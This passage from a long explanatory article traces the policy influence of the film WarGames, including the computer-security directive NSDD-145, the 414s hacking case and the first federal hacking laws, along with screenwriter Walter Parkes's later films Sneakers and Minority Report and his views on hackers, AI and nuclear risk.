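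After that, according to Kaplan, the subject dropped out of high-level politics. When real intrusions revived it about a dozen years after NSDD-145, senior officials in the Clinton administration either didn't remember the directive or had never heard of it. The hacker David Scott Lewis credits the film with a much larger effect, telling MEL Magazine that after Reagan saw it, both superpowers took weapons systems offline and put more people in the loop. The released text of NSDD-145 doesn't deal with launch procedures, and Lewis offers no evidence for his claim about the Soviets.

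### The 414s and the first hacking law

Congress had a real case to consider alongside the film. In the summer of 1983 the FBI identified a group of teenagers and young men in Milwaukee who called themselves the 414s, after their telephone area code. They had used home computers and modems to enter dozens of systems, including one at the Sloan-Kettering cancer center in New York and an unclassified one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. They often got in with unchanged default passwords. By most accounts the group had started before *WarGames* opened, so the film didn't give them the idea.

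*WarGames* gave reporters a way to describe the 414s. Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the group, appeared on the cover of *Newsweek* in early September. On 26 September he testified before a House subcommittee chaired by Glickman, which also watched a clip from the film at the hearing. The 414s' break-ins made the film look plausible, and the film suggested how much worse a break-in could be.

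Bankston told MEL Magazine that lawmakers described the film as a realistic depiction of the threat. In its 1984 report, the House Judiciary Committee more narrowly called the film a "realistic representation" of the personal computer's ability to dial numbers automatically and gain access to other machines. It did not endorse the idea that a teenager could reach a machine that launched missiles. The screenwriters had learned about the automatic dialing and access to other machines from hackers.

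Congress passed the first federal law against computer intrusion in October 1984, as part of a larger crime bill. It covered only unauthorized access to classified information, certain financial and credit records, and government computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 widened the law to include computer fraud, damage to computers used by the government or banks, and trafficking in passwords. Congress has amended the act several times since, and it is still the main federal law on hacking.

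*AMMC #2* presents the film as leading directly to the 1986 act and omits the earlier history. Senator Abraham Ribicoff had introduced a federal computer crime bill in 1977, and Florida passed a state law in 1978. As with NSDD-145, people in government were already working on the problem before the film. Still, the evidence that the film affected Congress is better than the evidence that it affected the White House, because lawmakers used it in a hearing and cited it in a report. This shows that they found it persuasive or useful, but not that it changed any votes.

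### The teenage hacker in public life

The media scholar Stephanie Ricker Schulte argues in "The *WarGames* Scenario" (2008) that the film gave Americans their first widely shared picture of a computer network. She says journalists and politicians came to see the technology much as they saw the boys using it, as powerful, immature and in need of supervision, which allowed the government to step in as a kind of parent. Her argument fits the hearing, where the most famous witness was 17. It explains less about the laws that followed, which defined offenses by the type of computer or information involved and weren't particularly aimed at the young. It doesn't fit NSDD-145 at all, because Latham and his colleagues were thinking about foreign spies.

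Bankston calls David Lightman the first popular version of the hacker as a young male loner, a type that continued through the television series *Mr. Robot*. He considers the type partly accurate but damaging, because many hackers never break the law and many computer experts are women. Parkes has also worried about glorifying hackers.

David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, uses the term "WarGames effect" for a broader pattern in which experts help filmmakers show a frightening future so that the public will support action to prevent it. Kirby told MEL Magazine that the effect works like the Ghost of Christmas Future in *A Christmas Carol*, because the audience learns that the future can still be changed. His examples include the scientists who advised on *Contagion* to draw attention to epidemics. Others worked on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* partly to stop people from laughing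 at the danger of asteroids, and public hearings on that danger followed.

*WarGames* is an imperfect example of the effect named after it. Ware had spent years trying to get officials to take network security seriously, but Lasker and Parkes approached him, and there is no sign that he saw their thriller as part of that effort. The film still brought his warning to people who had never read his papers, including the president.

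The film also made breaking into computers look like fun, as John Badham had intended when he lightened the script. It introduced some viewers to hacking or to a career in technology. Bankston, who went on to specialize in technology and privacy law, says science fiction is part of the reason he does that work, and *WarGames* is his favorite film. Lewis credits the film with inspiring DEF CON, an annual hacker conference that draws thousands of people. He says the conference still shows it every couple of years, and that people bring their children.

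## Parkes's later films and his views on hackers, AI and nuclear weapons

Parkes and Lasker had the idea for *Sneakers* (1992), their second film about hackers, in 1981 while they were researching *WarGames*. They wrote it with its director, Phil Alden Robinson. The film follows a tiger team, a group of specialists that companies hire to break into their own buildings and computers and report the weak points. David Scott Lewis, the hacker who advised on *WarGames*, told MEL Magazine that he did similar work on contract when it was still "unheard of".

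Robert Redford plays the team's leader, Martin Bishop. In 1969 Bishop and his friend Cosmo used computers to move money from causes they hated to causes they liked. The police caught Cosmo, and Bishop has lived under a false name ever since. Men who claim to work for the NSA offer to clear his record if his team steals a small box from a mathematician named Gunter Janek. The team gets the box and discovers it can break the encryption on the country's most secure computers. The men actually work for Cosmo, who is now in organized crime and wants to erase financial and property records so that nobody is rich or poor.

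### Why a code breaker is so powerful

Much encryption depends on a calculation that is easy in one direction and hard in the other. Anyone can multiply the prime numbers 53 and 61 to get 3,233, but finding the two primes from 3,233 takes longer. When the primes have hundreds of digits, a computer can still multiply them almost instantly, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them in a useful amount of time. Leonard Adleman, Ron Rivest and Adi Shamir built the RSA system on this difference in 1977. Anyone can use the product of the primes to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires knowing the primes, which Janek has found a shortcut for recovering.

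RSA keys can also prove who sent a message, so someone with Janek's shortcut could pose as a bank or a government office as well as read its mail. This makes Cosmo's plan to change records somewhat more plausible. The film still exaggerates what the box could do. Many systems in 1992 used other kinds of encryption, which factoring wouldn't break, and an intruder would also need access to each computer and permission to change its files.

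Adleman wrote the lecture in which Janek hints at the discovery. He recalls in *My involvement with the movie Sneakers* that Lasker first came to him with two ideas, a film about cryptography and one about patients who wake up after many years. Adleman said the second sounded much more interesting, and he next heard of Lasker when *Awakenings* was released. When Lasker returned to the cryptography film, Adleman agreed to write the scene if his wife could meet Redford. He spent a long time making slides on his Mac, but Lasker had someone redraw them by hand because that looked more realistic.

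The lecture starts from the number field sieve, the fastest factoring method known at the time, and goes on to what Adleman calls a fantasy. Some of the fantasy is sound mathematics. In the dialogue Polster and Ross transcribe in *Sneakers (1992)*, Janek combines several abelian extensions of the rational numbers and says they must fit inside one cyclotomic field, a number system built from the roots of 1. This follows from the Kronecker–Weber theorem, but Adleman invented the idea that it leads to fast factoring.

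Two years after *Sneakers* came out, the mathematician Peter Shor found a fast way for a quantum computer to factor large numbers. Science News' *Robert Redford film foretold Shor's quantum computing bombshell* gives the film too much credit, since Janek's box has nothing to do with quantum computing. But Lasker, Parkes and Robinson did understand how much depends on nobody finding a shortcut for factoring. IT Brew (2026) reports that companies are racing to protect their data with encryption that could withstand a quantum computer.

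### Cosmo's speech and the NSA

Cosmo tells Bishop that ones and zeros run the world and that there is a war on. "It's about who controls the information," he says. He means the power to change information as well as to read it, so someone who can change a bank's files decides what the bank believes about its customers.

The speech reportedly made a strong impression on Mike McConnell, who ran the NSA when the film came out. Kalat writes in *Nervous System* that McConnell told his staff to see *Sneakers*, got a print to show senior officials, and considered it the agency's mission statement. He then created the post of director of information warfare, which Kalat says he based on the film. The Governance Post's review of Kaplan's *Dark Territory* makes the more modest claim that Cosmo's line inspired McConnell to speed up the agency's move into the digital age.

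The film probably gave McConnell a good way to explain the NSA's new mission to his staff, but he needed a new mission anyway. He had taken over an agency that still concentrated on Soviet radio signals after the Soviet Union had collapsed and communications were going digital. The agency did change, and Washingtonian reports that under McConnell it set up an information warfare unit that could break into an adversary's networks. The speech was an odd choice, though, because the villain gives it, and at the end of the film Bishop secretly disables the box before handing it to the NSA. He has realized that it only works on American systems, so the agency could use it to spy on the FBI and the White House.

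At the Council on Foreign Relations in 2016, Kaplan described an exercise that illustrated control of information. In 1997, a team of 25 NSA hackers used commercially available equipment to get into the Defense Department's networks. E-mails went to the wrong people or arrived with their contents changed. One person affected was recorded saying that he no longer trusted his command and control. Creating such doubt during a crisis could help an enemy even if it learned no secrets.

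### *Minority Report* and the futurists

Parkes produced *Minority Report* (2002) but didn't write it, so its ideas are less directly his own. The film's production designer, Alex McDowell, recalls in MIT's *Notes following the Science in Hollywood* (2003) that Parkes put the director, Steven Spielberg, in touch with Peter Schwartz, the futurist who had helped with *WarGames*. This introduction was Parkes's main contribution to the film's research. At the time, Spielberg had a short story by Philip K. Dick but no script. In 1999 Schwartz's consultancy, GBN, brought about a dozen experts to a hotel in Santa Monica for two days of closed discussion with the filmmakers. McDowell says the experts supported some of the designers' ideas and debunked others, and that this changed both the story and the look of the film.

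The experts included a computer scientist, a cultural anthropologist and a program director from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. According to ASU News' *'Minority Report' futurists regroup at ASU for 2 days of events* (2016), they imagined advertising that followed people everywhere and robot insects that explored dangerous places. In the finished film, set in Washington in 2054, scanners read the eyes of passersby. Billboards use the scans to greet shoppers by name, and the police use them to find suspects.

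The forecast about advertising was good, although real advertisers mostly track people through their phones and browsers. Joel Garreau, who took part in the 1999 meeting, told ASU News that the group was so accurate because its members "were inventing these futures", which makes their foresight less impressive. People can also easily remember the successful predictions and forget the failed ones, such as cars that drive down the sides of buildings. Spielberg chose some of the technology for the audience's sake. McDowell's team knew phones might shrink into jewelry or clothing, but Spielberg wanted a phone that people would recognize.

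The idea of convicting people of crimes they haven't committed yet came from Dick's story, although ASU News credits it to the meeting. In the film, three psychics foresee murders, and a police unit arrests the killers before they act. Its chief, played by Tom Cruise, trusts the system until the psychics foresee him killing a man he has never met.

Punishing a predicted crime has two problems. The first is that once the police have stopped a murder, nobody can tell whether the suspect would have gone through with it. People who receive a missile warning must also decide whether to act on a prediction, but if they wait, radar or an explosion will show whether it was right. The second problem is that people can change their minds, particularly if they learn what others expect them to do. The psychics also sometimes disagree, and the founders of the program have kept secret the dissenting visions,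 the "minority reports" of the title.

Real crime-prediction software produces probabilities, which makes punishment even harder to justify. If 70 of every 100 people with a certain score go on to commit a crime, locking them all up means locking up 30 who would not have. The box in *Sneakers* is dangerous because it lets its owner read or change other people's information. Better computer security could not solve the problem with prediction, which can harm someone even when the police use only accurate, legally obtained records.

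### Pride and guilt about hackers

In 2008, 25 years after the release of *WarGames*, Parkes told MovieWeb that computers had been "more of a fringe thing" when he and Lasker wrote the film, and that neither of them had any inkling they were writing about "a wave of the future".

He also told a story about Dabney Coleman, who plays McKittrick, the engineer who wants to take people out of the launch process. Coleman said he didn't understand what he was doing in the scene where McKittrick makes his case. Parkes explained that McKittrick sees computers as an extension of his own personality, while the officers believe in a human chain of control and feel threatened by him. Coleman only wanted to know whether his character was in a hurry. Parkes told the story as a lesson in writing for actors, but it is also his fullest account of why someone would automate a launch system. The account is psychological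 and leaves out McKittrick's better argument, which is about deterrence.

By 2016 Parkes was more concerned about the hackers. That March he appeared on a podcast from Passcode, the security section of The Christian Science Monitor. In *Screenwriter Walter Parkes on how fiction can inspire change*, he says he had asked himself whether he and Lasker had turned people who are often "very destructive into heroes". Kaplan, who interviewed him for *Dark Territory*, had only recently told him about Reagan's question and the directive that followed. The news made him proud and relieved. He was also glad that his films had led people into security work and "didn't just create the forerunners of the Sony hack".

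The Sony hack is a poor example of what worried Parkes. North Korea broke into Sony Pictures in 2014. According to Kaplan, the NSA had penetrated the country's networks so thoroughly that its analysts could later see what the hackers had seen on their screens. Those hackers worked for a government and would have had the job even if no Hollywood film had made hacking look heroic. His worry applies better to teenagers who break into computers for fun.

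Parkes went further in March 2017 at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas. *The co-writer of WarGames says he didn’t anticipate the dark side* (Robertson, 2017) reports that Parkes said he and Lasker had never thought about "the dark side of David Lightman" or imagined that the world's systems would join into "one big cybergrid", where a hacker could do far more damage. He said he had sometimes felt "somewhat guilty" and wondered whether they had romanticized hacking.

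Parkes was a little hard on himself when he counted the characters in *Sneakers* among the romantic rebels, since Cosmo is a hacker who would ruin the economy in the name of equality. At the same event, Parkes described a young director's idea for a remake of *WarGames* in which David discovers how much power he has, starts handing out his own justice, and uses social equality as an excuse for selfishness. This version of David resembles Cosmo, whom Parkes had helped write 25 years earlier.

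### Do young people change the world?

Parkes told the same audience that the main thing the film got right was that people in their garages or bedrooms would change the world, not the government, IBM or "Ma Bell", the old telephone monopoly. One of the two writers said almost the same thing on StarTalk in 2023, adding that most innovation over the next 20 years came from outside big companies. The transcript doesn't label the speakers, but the wording is so similar that this was almost certainly Parkes.

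He has a point about the personal computer, which owed a lot to young hobbyists. But the podcast guests' example was the Macintosh, released in 1984, when Apple was already a large public company. The internet grew out of the Defense Department's ARPANET.

His claim fits AI less well. In late 2026 the leading models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic and OpenAI are fairly young companies, which lends his view some support, but they are also rich and powerful institutions. Training a leading model takes data centers that no teenager could pay for. A teenager can still find a use for a model that its makers never thought of, or use it to do harm.

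WarGames gives a better picture of AI than Parkes's summary of the film. An established scientist built Joshua, the military runs it, and the teenager only finds a way in.

### The Future of Life Award

On 13 November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity such as AI and nuclear weapons, gave Parkes and Lasker its annual award. One of the two screenwriters joked on StarTalk that choosing them was the institute's one lapse in judgment. They shared the award with three makers of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas that more than 100 million Americans watched in November 1983.

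The press release in the Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2023* (2023) credits both films with "a profound role in reducing the threat of nuclear war". For *WarGames*, the evidence is the directive on computer security that Reagan signed after seeing it. Even if the film caused the directive, the directive may not have made nuclear war less likely. It could have kept an intruder out of a military computer, but nobody has shown that an intruder could have started a war through one. Better protection against hackers wouldn't have prevented the false alarms of 1979, 1980 or 1983.

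The case for *The Day After* is more relevant, because the institute says the film changed Reagan's mind about nuclear policy and led him to sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. But he signed it in 1987, four years after the film came out, and the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, acknowledged on StarTalk that the Soviet Union had a new leader by then, Mikhail Gorbachev. Weinberg's denial that movies shaped Reagan's nuclear policy also applies to this film.

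Both films could have reduced the danger by changing public opinion, but the institute doesn't measure whether *WarGames* did. It had more direct evidence when it honored Stanislav Petrov in 2018, because he had judged an actual warning to be false. The award to Parkes and Lasker makes more sense as recognition for explaining a danger well.

Parkes's own statement for the award was more restrained than the press release. He said that the writers' research had led them to "the undeniable truth about the existential threat posed by nuclear weapons", and that he was glad the film's message still resonated, but he didn't say that the film had made war less likely. On StarTalk, he said that some current cybersecurity laws "sort of have their foundation" in Reagan's screening, and he mentioned a book that reported this. He had learned the story from Kaplan, so his account isn't independent evidence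 for it.

### Joshua, 40 years later

Parkes's most direct comments on AI also come from the 2023 podcast. When the host, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, asked what film someone should make now, Parkes said that stories about AI still relied on old tropes. He mentioned James Cameron, who made *The Terminator*, and called AI "a much more complex issue than that". He didn't explain what the films get wrong. He also doubted that a writer could write a good film by starting from a concept.

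Parkes had one idea for a sequel, in which Joshua has been alive online all this time, learning as the line between the virtual and physical worlds faded. The premise is promising because this time people, rather than Joshua, might be unable to tell a simulation from reality. But Parkes offered it as "a good story", so it is weak evidence of how he expects real AI systems to behave.

Tyson made the clearest policy statement on the podcast. He had served on a Pentagon advisory board which concluded that AI could help identify targets but a human must be in the loop for any decision to kill. One of the writers responded by recalling the opening of *WarGames*. Neither said whether the board's rule was strong enough, or whether it should also cover software that advises a president.

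In 2025, The Cipher Brief, a national security news outlet, gave Parkes its Impact Through Storytelling Award. He discussed the influence of *WarGames* in the outlet's 49-minute podcast *National Security Hollywood Style* (2025), released on 24 March. The awards dinner followed on 18 April. The Cipher Brief (2025) gives its honors for contributions to the public discussion of security, which are easier to demonstrate than a reduction in nuclear risk.

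That podcast appears to be his latest major interview about the film. He has also talked about imagination and virtual reality on The Imagination Desk, which fits his current work as chairman of Dreamscape Learn. He doesn't appear to have proposed any policy on AI, such as a law, a treaty or a limit on its use in nuclear command.
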